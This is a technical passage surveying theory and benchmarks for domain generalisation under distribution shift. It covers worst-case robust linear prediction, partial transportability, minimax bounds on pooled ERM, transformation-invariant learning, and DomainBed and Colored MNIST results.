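Kostin and colleagues first tested the theory on simulated data with 15 inputs and seven training domains. One domain was the unshifted reference and the other six had random shifts of length 1, so the training data revealed six directions and left nine unseen. The true coefficient vector had length 10. They chose its component in the unseen directions to point opposite to the least-squares solution, the least favourable choice for that method.

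When the test shifts stayed within the six seen directions, the errors of anchor regression and the worst-case robust predictor levelled off as the shifts grew stronger, while the error of least squares rose linearly. The seen shifts were then fixed at $\gamma=40$, and shifts were added in two of the nine unseen directions, with $\gamma'$ between 0 and 2. All three errors now rose linearly, but the error of the worst-case robust predictor rose much more slowly than the other two and stayed close to the theoretical limit.

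These simulations confirm that the predictor can be estimated from finite data when the assumptions hold. They don't show how often real problems resemble the worst case, because the true coefficients were chosen adversarially and the predictor received the correct value of $\gamma'$.

The second experiment used measurements of gene activity in single human cells. In some of the cells, biologists had suppressed one gene. Kostin and colleagues selected 28 genes that were active in all unmodified cells and used each in turn as the label. The inputs were the three genes most strongly associated with the label. This gave 28 prediction problems, each with three possible interventions on an input.

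For each problem, they trained on 10,691 unmodified cells and 20 cells in which one of the three input genes had been suppressed. The test data contained new cells with the same intervention, cells in which one of the other two input genes had been suppressed, or a mixture. The share of test cells with an unseen intervention was 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. They also varied the strength of the shift by including only cells in which the suppressed gene's activity was closest to normal, or cells in which it was progressively further from normal.

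They compared five methods: least squares, anchor regression, their own predictor, invariant causal prediction, and distributionally robust invariant gradients (DRIG). Invariant causal prediction searches for inputs whose relation to the label is the same in all training domains. DRIG extends anchor regression to shifts that change the variance of the inputs as well as their mean.

When the test data included no unseen interventions, anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors. When they included some, both methods did worse than least squares, and the worst-case robust predictor did best, by a margin that grew with the share of unseen interventions. The errors of the earlier robust methods also rose considerably as the shifts became stronger, while the error of the worst-case robust predictor stayed relatively stable.

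This is better evidence than the simulation because real cells need not satisfy the linear model. It also shows that a method's rank on a benchmark can depend on whether the test shifts resemble the training shifts. But the 28 problems are not independent, because they all come from one dataset and many share genes. The published curves average over all problems and training interventions, which could hide problems where ignoring the unseen directions does harm. The experiment also used fixed settings for the robust methods, including $C_{\ker}=1$ for the new predictor, so it does not show how sensitive the ranking is to these settings.

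### Partial transportability

Jalaldoust and colleagues concurrently developed a related approach for causal models that need not be linear. The user supplies the causal diagram and the lists of changeable mechanisms described earlier. A predictor's risk on the target is transportable if the training distributions and these assumptions determine it. Otherwise, the method calculates the largest risk among all causal models consistent with the training distributions and the assumptions. Jalaldoust and colleagues note that larger samples cannot remove this uncertainty about the target risk, so it is an identification limit.

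One of their examples has a binary input $X$, a binary label $Y$ that may depend on $X$, and a hidden variable that influences both. The target domain shares the mechanism for $Y with the first of two training domains and the mechanism for $X$ with the second. Predicting the opposite of $X$ is the best rule in both training domains, with errors of about 10% and 5%, calculated from the domains' equations.

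This rule can still fail almost completely on the target. In the first training domain, 23% of labels are 1, and in the second, 14% of inputs are 1. Both observations are compatible with $X$ having no effect on $Y$ and the hidden variable creating their whole association. In the target, the hidden variable could reverse this association, so that $X=1$ occurs only where $Y=1$. The rule is then wrong on the 14% of cases with $X=1$ and on the 77% with $Y=0$, for a total error of 91%.

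Jalaldoust and colleagues search all such worlds by using the fact that a binary label can respond to a binary input in only four ways: always 0, always 1, the same as the input, or the opposite. Any causal model for these two variables, however complicated its hidden part, is equivalent to a set of probabilities for the four responses and the two input values. Domains that share the mechanism for $Y$ have the same overall proportions of the four responses, but the training data only partly determine these proportions.

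The same representation gives a lower bound on the worst-case error of any predictor. One target that fits the training data and the diagram has $Y=1$ in every case, and another has $Y=0$ in about 96% of cases. Both have $X=1$ in 14% of cases. These targets are limiting cases, because the paper requires every combination of values to have positive probability. A weighted average of the errors on the two targets shows that no predictor can guarantee an error below 49.6%, while flipping a coin achieves 50%. Even with a correct causal diagram and two training domains where predictors are very accurate, the best guarantee here is therefore at most 0.4 percentage points better than chance.

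The number of possible responses grows quickly with the number of causes. A binary label with ten binary causes can respond in $2^{1024}$ ways, too many to list. Jalaldoust and colleagues therefore represent the mechanisms with neural networks, using the same parameters for domains that share a mechanism. They then use gradient-based optimisation to search for the model with the largest risk. They also propose Causal Robust Optimization, an iterative method that seeks the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk. This risk is the same kind of minimax value that Kostin and colleagues calculate, but for a shift set defined by a diagram.

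The two approaches require different knowledge. Kostin and colleagues point out that theirs needs data from several domains but no causal diagram. However, it assumes linear relations and requires limits on the size of the shift and of the unknown coefficients. Partial transportability needs no such limits because an error rate cannot exceed 100%, but the user has to know the causal diagram and which mechanisms are shared. An error in either can make the calculated bound too low.

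### Limits of the linear result

Kostin and colleagues regard the linear setting as the main limitation of their work. They expect the results to extend to cases where a few underlying variables shift linearly and a nonlinear function maps them to the observed inputs, such as images. They leave classification and more general shifts to future work. Their theorem also allows shifts only in the inputs. If the label's mechanism or the hidden variables can change, as in the example where $H$ shifts, the coefficients of the seen directions no longer guarantee protection.

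The theorem assumes that the distributions are known and gives no rate for finite samples. Estimating the seen directions is difficult because random variation makes every direction appear to shift slightly between two samples, so the learner must decide which shifts are real. Kostin and colleagues prove that their estimated predictor approaches the best one as the samples grow, provided that the estimates of the shift directions and of $\beta^{\mathcal S}$ approach their true values.

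The choice of $C$ matters even with unlimited data. For large unseen shifts, doubling $C_{\ker}$ roughly quadruples the limit. A larger $C_{\ker}$ also makes the best predictor ignore unseen directions at smaller shifts. In the two-input case, it ignores the second input from $\gamma'=1/C_{\ker}$, so setting $C_{\ker}=10$ instead of 1 lowers this threshold from 1 to 0.1. If the true coefficient is close to the least-squares one, the larger setting discards useful information.

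A new training domain can remove the need for such a choice. Kostin and colleagues suggest using their analysis to choose the next experiment by finding the unseen shift that would increase the risk most. In the two-input case, a domain that shifts the second input would reveal $\alpha$. The best excess risk would then be $(1-\alpha)^2\gamma'/(1+\gamma')$, which is always below 4. At $\gamma'=25$, the limit would fall from 26 to at most 3.85. With unlimited data, any nonzero shift in the second input is enough to identify $\alpha$. With finite data, halving the shift requires about four times as many examples to estimate $\alpha$ equally well.

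## Can any method beat pooled empirical risk minimisation?

Gouk, Bohdal, Li and Hospedales argue in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* that no general-purpose method can do substantially better than ERM. The 2024 revision of their paper supports this with minimax lower bounds for three classes of problems. If the claim holds, it would help explain why specialised methods have not reliably beaten ERM on DomainBed. Earlier results are mixed. Maximum likelihood, a form of ERM, is optimal up to a constant under covariate shift when the model is correct. However, Kostin and colleagues' robust predictor has a much lower worst-case risk than least squares when strong shifts occur in unseen directions.

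### Average error in new domains

Gouk and colleagues assume that the training domains and the new domains are drawn from the same population. The learner sees $n$ examples from each of $E$ domains and picks a predictor from a class $\mathcal{F}$. The predictor's risk is its average over the population of domains, which equals its risk on a single mixture of all of them. Pooled ERM therefore minimises an unbiased estimate of this risk, although its $En$ examples come from only $E$ domains.

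The bounds use the Rademacher complexity $\mathcal{R}_k$, which measures how well the class $\mathcal{F}$ can fit noise. For $k$ given inputs with random labels of $+1$ or $-1$, consider the highest correlation between the labels and the predictions of any member of $\mathcal{F}$, averaged over the random labels. $\mathcal{R}_k$ is the largest value of this average over all choices of $k$ inputs. It is 1 if the class can produce every labelling of some $k$ inputs, and about $1.6/\sqrt k$ for thresholds on a line.

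If the loss is the error rate, ERM's expected excess risk is at most

$$\mathcal{R}_{En}+\mathcal{R}_E.$$

The first term accounts for overfitting to the examples and the second for overfitting to the domains. For typical classes, the first is of order $1/\sqrt{En}$ and the second is of order $1/\sqrt E$.

The lower bound has the same two terms, up to constants, and comes from two kinds of population. In one, all domains are identical, so the learner has $En$ ordinary examples. In the other, each domain consists of a single labelled input repeated $n$ times, so the learner has only $E$ different examples. Ordinary learning theory then gives lower bounds of order $1/\sqrt{En}$ and $1/\sqrt E$, respectively. Knowing which domain an example came from doesn't help in either population, so methods designed to exploit domains gain no advantage.

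Gouk and colleagues describe the constants in the two bounds as relatively close. Their proof omits a factor of one half when it rewrites the error rate as a correlation, so the lower bound should be half as large. Suppose there are two inputs, the class contains all four labellings, and the learner sees one example. Their single-domain bound gives a minimum excess error of 50%, but a learner that copies the label it has seen and guesses the label of the other input has an excess error of at most 25%.

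With the correction, ERM's excess error for thresholds on a line is at most about 15% when there are 100 domains and 10,000 examples from each. The larger of the two lower bounds is about 1.6% in the same setting. A method with a guarantee several times better than 15% could therefore exist, although ERM's own worst case may also be well below 15%.

The argument also needs care under covariate shift, which requires the relation of label to input to be the same in every domain. Two domains that give the same input different labels violate this. In the extreme case of a single possible input, covariate shift makes all domains identical, so the error vanishes as $n$ grows, but the stated bound stays above zero for a fixed $E$. The problem disappears if there are enough possible inputs to give each domain its own, or if covariate shift is not assumed. The proof of ERM's guarantee never uses that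 assumption.

### Domains that resemble each other

The other two classes restrict how much domains can differ. In one, no two domains are further apart than $\sigma$, according to a measure such as total variation distance. In the other, no input is more than $\rho$ times as common in one domain as in another. Both also assume covariate shift. Ignoring constants and the complexity of $\mathcal{F}$, the bounds on excess risk are:

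| Restriction on domains | Guarantee for ERM | Lower bound for every learner |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond covariate shift | $1/\sqrt{En}+1/\sqrt E$ | $1/\sqrt{En}+1/\sqrt E$ |
| Distance at most $\sigma$ | $1/\sqrt{En}+\min(\sigma,\,1/\sqrt E)$ | $1/\sqrt{En}+\sigma/\sqrt E$ |
| Density ratio at most $\rho$ | $\rho/\sqrt{En}+(\rho-1)\times\text{training error}$ | $1/\sqrt{En}$ |

In the second row, the guarantee can exceed the lower bound by a factor of up to $1/\sigma$. Suppose the share of older patients varies between 40% and 50% across hospitals, and films from each age group have the same distribution everywhere. The total variation distance between hospitals is then at most 0.1, and the two bounds could differ by a factor of ten.

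For a class with a finite number $K$ of predictors, a tighter analysis closes most of this gap. A predictor's risk cannot differ by more than $\sigma$ between domains, so a standard inequality for random signs limits the between-domain part of ERM's excess to

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{E}}.$$

With 1,000 predictors, 100 hospitals and $\sigma=0.1$, this is 3.7 percentage points, compared with 10 from $\sigma$ alone. ERM is therefore better than its published guarantee suggests.

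In the third row, the bounds match only if the training error is close to zero. If some member of the class labels every input correctly, a single domain is sufficient, given enough data. Otherwise, the second part of the guarantee does not shrink with more data. With $\rho=2$ and a training error of 10%, it stays at 10 percentage points.

The lower bound is also too low here, as the following example shows. Suppose films of type $a$ always have label 0, films of type $b$ always have label 1, and every hospital has either one third or two thirds of type $a$. The density ratio is at most 2. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains only "label everything 0" and "label everything 1", the better choice depends on which kind of hospital is more common. Unlimited films from $E$ hospitals are then as informative as $E$ tosses of a slightly biased coin, so the earlier coin calculation gives a minimum excess error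 of $1/(24\sqrt E)$. ERM attains the order $1/\sqrt E$ because the guarantee in the first row still applies, so it is rate-optimal in this example, although this does not follow from the bounds in the third row.

A learner allowed to label the two types separately makes no errors in this example. The theorems compare ways of choosing from a fixed class, so a better class could still bring large gains. Gouk and colleagues illustrate this with MNIST digits placed on a larger grid. Each of the 1,369 possible positions is a domain. With some probability, the digit is also rotated by an angle specific to its domain. They trained two networks, keeping the total number of images fixed while varying the number of domains. One was a convolutional network that averages its features over all positions, so moving a digit barely affects its output. The other was a fully connected network without this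 property.

When rotations were rare, the convolutional network needed very few training domains to approach its best possible error. The fully connected network approached its own best error much more slowly, at the same rate for every rotation probability. Both networks used ordinary training, so the difference came from the class of predictors. According to Gouk and colleagues, the theoretical benefit requires every predictor in the class to be nearly invariant, and searching the training data for predictors that appear invariant is not enough.

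### Reweighted groups and an online game

*Generalization Bounds for Out-of-distribution Generalization*, presented at ICML in 2026, also reports that minimising the average empirical risk over the source domains gives an error rate that is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, without knowing or estimating the distance between source and target. The result holds "under some conditions", which the abstract does not list. Some conditions are necessary, because pooled ERM follows colour in the original Colored MNIST. If the target's $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1, pooled ERM has a worst-case error of 100%, compared with the minimax error of 25%.

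*An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2022) treats domain generalisation as an online game in which an adversary chooses the test distributions one after another. The adversary builds each distribution by reweighting the training groups. For interpolation, the weights are positive and add up to 1, which gives ordinary mixtures, while for extrapolation some weights may be negative. For example, the Colored MNIST domain with $p=0.9$ is 8 times the domain with $p=0.2$ minus 7 times the domain with $p=0.1$.

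Performance in an online game is usually measured by regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the single predictor that would have done best on the same sequence. ERM chooses the predictor that does best on the distributions revealed so far. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that ERM, possibly with added structured noise, is minimax-optimal for both interpolation and extrapolation. They also find that extrapolation is computationally much harder than interpolation but does not need significantly more data.

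A small example shows why noise can be necessary. Suppose there are two training domains, $A$ and $B$, and two predictors, each always right on one domain and always wrong on the other. The adversary first presents a mixture with 60% of $B$, which gives the predictor for $B$ a lower total error. ERM selects it, and the adversary presents $A$. The predictor for $A$ now has the lower total error, so ERM switches to it, and the adversary presents $B$. If this continues, ERM is wrong in every round after the first, while either predictor alone would be wrong in about half of the rounds. A learner that adds random noise to the totals before comparing them is harder to exploit, because the adversary cannot predict its choice.

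Low regret means doing well on the sequence as a whole. It does not prevent a high error on one of the distributions.

### A different goal

Judging predictors by their highest error over domains instead of their average error is enough to make pooled ERM fail. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* gives an example with two predictors. One has an error of 30% in every domain. The other makes no errors in half of the domains and has an error of 50% in the rest. ERM selects the second predictor because its average error is 25%, but its highest error is 20 percentage points above the first's.

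More domains make this outcome more likely. With unlimited data from each domain, ERM selects the uneven predictor whenever that predictor fails on fewer than 60% of the training domains. The probability of this is 69% with four random domains and 97% with 100. Min–max ERM selects the steady predictor whenever the sample includes at least one domain where the uneven predictor fails, which has a probability of 94% with four domains.

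Another method can avoid the 20-point gap with the same data, so the gap is neither an identification limit nor a sampling limit. It also does not contradict the results of Gouk and colleagues. For average risk, ERM's choice is correct, and min–max ERM is 5 percentage points worse.

A method for the worst case can still use ERM. If we give more than 60% of the total weight to the domains where the uneven predictor fails, weighted ERM selects the steady one. The remaining problem is to find suitable weights.

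### Shifts from known transformations

A method can also beat pooled ERM if it knows something about the shift. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, assume that every target distribution results from applying some transformation $T$ to the source inputs without changing their labels. The learner knows the set $\mathcal{T}$ of possible transformations, such as rotations or the removal of part of an image. It tries to get close to

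$$\mathrm{OPT}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\ \sup_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\ \Pr\big[f(T(x))\ne y\big],$$

the smallest worst-case error that any predictor in the class can have.

Their basic rule applies every transformation to the training sample and chooses the predictor with the lowest maximum error. Let $V_{\mathcal T}$ be the VC dimension of all combinations of a transformation followed by a predictor. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the rule's worst-case error is at most $\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon$ if the number of source examples is of order

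$$\frac{V_{\mathcal T}+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With this many examples, the measured error of every combination is close to its true error, so the predictor with the lowest maximum measured error also has nearly the lowest maximum true error.

Suppose the pooled training data in Colored MNIST has $p=0.15$ and a transformation swaps the two colours. A classifier that follows colour has 15% error on the original data and 85% after the swap, while one that follows shape has 25% error on both. ERM on the original data therefore follows colour, and the min–max rule follows shape. As with the earlier pair $p=0.1$ and $p=0.9$, no learner can guarantee an error below 25%. Montasser and colleagues call their setting covariate shift because each image keeps its label. But the swap reverses the relation between colour and label, so this example is not covariate shift in the usual sense.

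Learning with a known set of transformations can require no extra data. If the predictors start with an unrestricted linear map $W$, as fully connected networks do, and $T$ is linear, then $WT$ is also a linear map. Applying a transformation before a predictor therefore gives another predictor in the class, so $V_{\mathcal T}$ is no larger than the ordinary VC dimension. The colour swap is linear because it only exchanges two colour channels. Montasser and colleagues also list convolutional networks as an example, but a convolution is a restricted linear map, so this argument does not cover them directly.

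In other cases, the transformations can greatly increase the number of examples needed for learning. For any number $k$, Montasser and colleagues construct a class with a VC dimension of 1 and a set of transformations for which $V_{\mathcal T}$ is at least $k$. Any learner that has to output a member of the class then needs a number of examples proportional to $V_{\mathcal T}$. It is an open question whether a learner that may output predictors outside the class can avoid this requirement.

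The rule requires searching over predictors and transformations together, which can be difficult. Montasser and colleagues show how to use existing ERM software instead. If some predictor makes no errors under any transformation, it is enough to run ERM once on the sample and all its transformed copies, as in ordinary data augmentation, because zero average error implies zero error under each transformation.

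When some errors are unavoidable, a low average error can again hide a high error under one transformation. For a finite set of transformations, their algorithm therefore runs weighted ERM repeatedly, starting with equal weights. After each run, it raises the relative weight of the transformations with the most errors. After about $8\ln|\mathcal T|/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, it predicts by choosing one of the trained predictors at random. The error under every transformation is then at most $\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon$. With 100 transformations and $\varepsilon=5\%$, this takes about 14,700 runs of ERM, which would be impractical for a large network.

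Montasser and colleagues argue informally that the set of transformations generally has to be finite if the algorithm can only call ERM. Suppose all source inputs equal 5 and have a negative label, and transformations can add any positive whole number. ERM on finitely many of these shifts may return a threshold just above the largest shifted input, and that predictor fails on all larger shifts.

Including too many transformations can make the min–max rule worse than ERM on the pooled transformed data. In one of Montasser and colleagues' examples, one predictor has errors of 1%, 1% and 49% under three transformations, while another has 49% under all three. Their maximum errors are equal, so the min–max rule may return the second. Pooled ERM returns the first, whose average error is 17% instead of 49%. For such cases, Montasser and colleagues propose a different rule for achieving low error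 on as many transformations as possible.

Assumptions about shared features can have a similar benefit. In *Beyond Discrepancy*, Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2026) assume that an unknown projection of the inputs onto features connects source and target. They show that a learner can use this connection to learn from far fewer target examples.

### Better constants and narrower classes

The results for average risk show that ERM's worst-case excess error falls at the best possible rate, but another method could still have a third of ERM's error at every sample size. When the error is proportional to $1/\sqrt E$, that method would need only one ninth as many domains for the same accuracy. This reduction matters far more than the rate if collecting data from a new hospital takes months.

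Even the rate depends on how ERM pools the data. Gouk and colleagues average the training loss over domains, each with the same number of examples. Suppose one of ten hospitals supplies 9,000 films and the other nine supply 111 each. As in the earlier example, a predictor's error averages 20% across hospitals, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The average over all films estimates the population error with a standard error of about 7.2 points, because one hospital has 90% of the weight. Giving each hospital equal weight reduces this to about 2.8 points. If one hospital always supplied 90% of the films, adding more hospitals would never bring the film-weighted standard error below 7.2 points.

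A learner can also keep ERM's worst-case rate while doing much better on some problems. It can train both ERM and a specialised method on half of the domains, then choose the one with the lower average error on the other half. With $k$ held-out domains, the learner's expected error exceeds that of the better method by at most $0.61/\sqrt k$, which is of the same order as ERM's limit. With 50 held-out domains and a specialised method whose average error is 30 percentage points lower than ERM's, the learner wrongly chooses ERM with probability at most 11%, so its average error is still at least 26 points lower than ERM's. This works only when the held-out domains and the targets come from the same population.

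## How close do practical methods come to the limits?

For most benchmarks, nobody knows how close any method comes to a minimax limit, because the published scores and bounds measure different things. Colored MNIST is an exception because we can calculate its limits exactly. How far a method falls short of them depends on what the learner is allowed to assume.

### What a fair comparison needs

We can compare a method's score with a bound only if both use the same loss and the same shift set. The method must also have the same information as the learners in the theorem, so a bound for learners that see only source data doesn't apply to a method tuned on labelled target examples. We also need the bound's constant, because a limit of $c/\sqrt E$ with unknown $c$ gives no number to compare with the score. The test must also include targets close to the method's worst case.

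An average over a few held-out datasets does not show how close a method comes to a minimax limit. Suppose a benchmark has four domains, and researchers hold out each one in turn and average the four scores. They have not specified the set of shifts the method must handle, so there is no limit to compare the average with. The average can also hide a domain where the method fails. And because the training data change each time, the four scores belong to four different problems.

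Reporting the worst of the four scores would only partly help, because the shift set may contain a worse target that nobody tested. Good scores on a few targets therefore can't prove that a method is close to the limit, although a very bad score on one allowed target can prove that it is far away.

A method's score on one test distribution can be above or below the minimax value without contradicting it. If $p$ in Colored MNIST can be anything from 0 to 1, no learner can exceed 75% accuracy at every $p$. A learner that follows colour still gets 90% at $p=0.1$, but only 10% at $p=0.9$.

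Kostin and colleagues come close to a fair comparison in their simulations, because they generated the shifts themselves and could calculate the limit. In their gene-expression experiment, however, the true coefficients and the full set of possible shifts are unknown.

### DomainBed in 2020

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed because earlier studies had used different networks, datasets and tuning procedures. They compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets, including Colored MNIST, Rotated MNIST, PACS (art, cartoons, photos and sketches) and TerraIncognita (wildlife photos from cameras in different places). They held out each domain in turn and trained on the others. For each algorithm and held-out domain, they tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, which are values set before training, such as the learning rate.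 They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

A benchmark also needs a rule for choosing among the 20 trained networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested three:

- Training-domain validation picks the setting with the highest accuracy on spare examples from the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains without one of the training domains, measures accuracy there, and averages over the choice of that domain.
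- Test-domain validation uses spare labelled examples from the target itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to benchmark, but report it for comparison.

The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets. CORAL and MMD, the strongest competitors, both encourage a network's features to have similar distributions in all training domains.

| Selection rule | ERM | Best other method | ERM on Colored MNIST |
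|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 52.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) | 34.2% |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) | 58.5% |

Under every rule, no method beat ERM's average by more than one point. ERM also beat the best published results on four datasets, including PACS, where it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning explain this, and note that the same improvements might help competing methods. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still credits DomainBed with showing that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation.

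The averages depend heavily on Colored MNIST, which accounts for about four fifths of ERM's drop from 67.0% to 63.8%. With test-domain validation, IRM has a slightly higher average than ERM (69.2% against 68.9%), but its average on the other six datasets is 1.8 points lower.

The methods tested in DomainBed performed about equally well on average, but this doesn't show that they were close to a limit. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask whether ERM is as good as it gets or "simply as bad as every other alternative", and how to establish what is achievable.

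Existing bounds don't show how close practical methods come to the limit on PACS. With three training domains, the earlier coin calculation gives a minimum excess error of about 7 percentage points, even with unlimited images. But that minimum holds for a specially constructed population of domains, and nobody knows whether image styles resemble it.

The published error bars don't cover this uncertainty either. ERM's accuracy on PACS is 88.1% for art, 77.9% for cartoons, 97.8% for photos and 79.1% for sketches. If these four styles were a random sample of image styles, the average accuracy would have a standard error of about 4.6 points. The reported standard error is 0.5 points because it measures only how much the average varies when the study is repeated on the same four styles.

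### Colored MNIST scores and their limits

DomainBed's Colored MNIST has three domains, with $p$ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. By the earlier calculation, pooled ERM with unlimited data classifies by colour if the average $p$ of its training domains is below 0.25, and by shape if the average is between 0.25 and 0.75. The table compares the predicted accuracy with ERM's measured accuracy under each selection rule.

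| Training domains | Test domain | Predicted | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.1 | 75% | 72.7% | 46.0% | 72.3% |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.2 | 75% | 73.2% | 46.6% | 73.1% |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.9 | 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Average | | 53.3% | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |

With training-domain validation, ERM performs almost exactly as the calculation predicts. Its accuracy is within about two points of 75% on two tests and about 10% on the third, so its 52.0% average is not the result of guessing.

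The low scores with leave-one-domain-out validation probably come from the selection rule. Suppose the training domains have $p=0.1$ and $p=0.9$. A network that trains well on one domain learns to rely on colour and is only 10% accurate on the other. A network that has learned nothing scores 50%, so the rule selects settings that train badly. When the final network is trained on both domains with such a setting, its accuracy should be near 50%.

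How these scores compare with the limits depends on the shift set. Take the hardest test, with training domains at 0.1 and 0.2 and a target at 0.9:

- If the learner may assume that $p$ stays between 0.1 and 0.2, the target lies outside the shift set, so ERM's 10% tells us nothing about its distance from the 80% limit.
- If shape is reliable but $p$ can take any value, the limit is 75%, and ERM falls 65 points short.
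- If shape may reverse too, the limit is 50%. ERM falls 40 points short and does much worse than a coin flip.

All nine methods scored between 10.0% and 10.5% on this test with training-domain validation. A predictor that follows shape would score 75%, so the methods' close agreement does not mean they have reached a limit.

With test-domain validation, IRM reached 65.2%, about 10 points below the limit for predicting from shape, the reliable feature. But that limit does not apply here, because the selection rule used target labels. A learner with enough target labels could discover that colour is reversed and reach 90%.

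The training data give some reason to prefer shape, because its accuracy is 75% in both training domains, while the accuracy of colour falls from 90% to 80%. A learner that uses only relations that stay constant would therefore choose shape. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call it an untestable assumption that such a relation also holds in the target. They also forbid building too much knowledge of the synthetic datasets into a method, so a network designed to ignore colour would reach the limit but violate this restriction.

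The choice of training domains matters as much as the choice of method. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports experiments that added a fourth domain. The baseline methods' worst-case accuracy was still far below their median accuracy when colour was right 70% of the time in the added domain, but close to it when colour was wrong 80% of the time. Pooled ERM should behave this way, because only the second addition raises the average $p$ above 0.25.

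*FML-bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that carry out research, still sets the goal of higher average accuracy than ERM on this dataset's unseen domains while maintaining accuracy on the training domains. These two goals conflict on the hardest test, where predicting from shape instead of colour raises accuracy on the unseen domain from 10% to 75% but lowers it on the training domains from 85% to 75%.

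### Stronger baselines and different rankings

The result that no method clearly beats ERM depends on how people train ERM. *ERM++* (2023) keeps DomainBed's training procedure and default hyperparameters and adds components to them. It outperforms the original ERM baseline by 15% with vision transformers, a newer type of network, and gives later methods a better starting point. A method that beats the 2020 version of ERM can therefore still lose to a better-trained version.

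The theorems about ERM don't distinguish between these versions. For a large network, many predictors have almost the same training loss, and the starting weights and training procedure determine which one the network learns. A better procedure can therefore change the measured score greatly without contradicting any theorem about rates.

Newer results on PACS also show how the ranking depends on the choice between average and worst-domain accuracy. These figures come from a table in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026):

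| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy in its worst domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83.8% | 76.0% |
| DynMoE | 85.2% | 71.7% |
| SAGM | 86.4% | 80.7% |
| GMoE | 87.3% | 76.7% |

GMoE has the highest average accuracy in the table, but its worst-domain accuracy is less than a point above ERM's. DynMoE has a higher average than ERM but lower worst-domain accuracy. SAGM, which looks for solutions whose loss changes little when the weights change, has the highest worst-domain accuracy, although its accuracy on sketches has an uncertainty of 3.2 points. ERM's average is about two points lower here than in DomainBed's 2020 results, so differences in implementation can be as large as many reported improvements.

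### When both accuracies rise together

On many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy on the source also have higher accuracy on the target, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line". This seems to suggest that ordinary training already works well and that misleading correlations are rare.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the pattern comes from the choice of test data. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on a spurious feature, one whose relation to the label is unstable. When these conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears. Most of the leading datasets they examined still show it, which suggests that these datasets don't test robustness to spurious correlations.

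Colored MNIST shows how this can happen. Suppose the pooled training data have $p=0.15$, and different models follow colour on different shares $w$ of the inputs and shape on the rest. Their accuracies are

$$\text{source: }\ 0.75+0.10\,w,\qquad \text{target: }\ 0.75+(0.25-p)\,w.$$

Models that rely more on colour do better on both source and target if the target has $p=0.2$. If the target has $p=0.9$, they still do better on the source but do much worse on the target. A benchmark with only the first target would favour models that rely on colour, without showing how poorly they do on the second. Both targets belong to the shift set with a limit of 75%, but only the second is close to the worst case.

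Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays partly from the chest tubes that doctors insert after diagnosis. Relying on tubes raises the model's accuracy on a test set where most patients with a collapsed lung already have a tube, but leads it to miss the condition in untreated patients.

A dataset that is unsuitable for this purpose can still test something useful. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes diversity shift, where the target contains new kinds of inputs, from correlation shift, where the relation between some feature and the label changes. PACS mainly contains diversity shift, and Colored MNIST was built to show correlation shift. A method's score on the sketches in PACS is evidence of how well it handles new image styles, even if it gives little evidence of how well it handles reversed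 correlations.

Pooling the test examples can also hide a reversed correlation. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a gradient-based search to find coherent subsets of test data where accuracy on the line fails. They report that these subsets sometimes contain more than half of the test set, and that within them higher source accuracy predicts lower target accuracy.

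In Colored MNIST, too, relying on colour can raise overall accuracy while lowering it for most images. This happens if 60% of the test images have $p=0.3$ and 40% have $p=0$, which gives an overall average of 0.18. The search specifically targets subsets where the usual pattern fails, so its results can't be used to estimate how often a whole new domain would behave the same way. They do show that a single average can't rule out serious failures.

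### Large pretrained models

Most recent methods start from a model such as CLIP, which learned from at least 400 million examples to match images with captions. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) asked how much of the progress on DomainBed comes from this pretraining. They measured how closely the pretrained model already associated each test image with a text description of its correct label, and used this measure to divide the images in five of DomainBed's datasets into well-aligned and poorly aligned groups.

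Every method in the table below starts from the same pretrained model. CLIPood, the best single method, keeps the trained network close to the pretrained one.

| Method | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no further training | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| Training that includes the target domain | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

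CLIPood beats ERM by 12.6 points, so DomainBed's finding from 2020 doesn't carry over to this setting. ERM does worse than the pretrained model does with no further training. Ordinary training on the source domains apparently overwrites useful knowledge that CLIPood preserves. The theorems on ERM's optimality don't cover this comparison, because they assume the learner has data only from the source domains.

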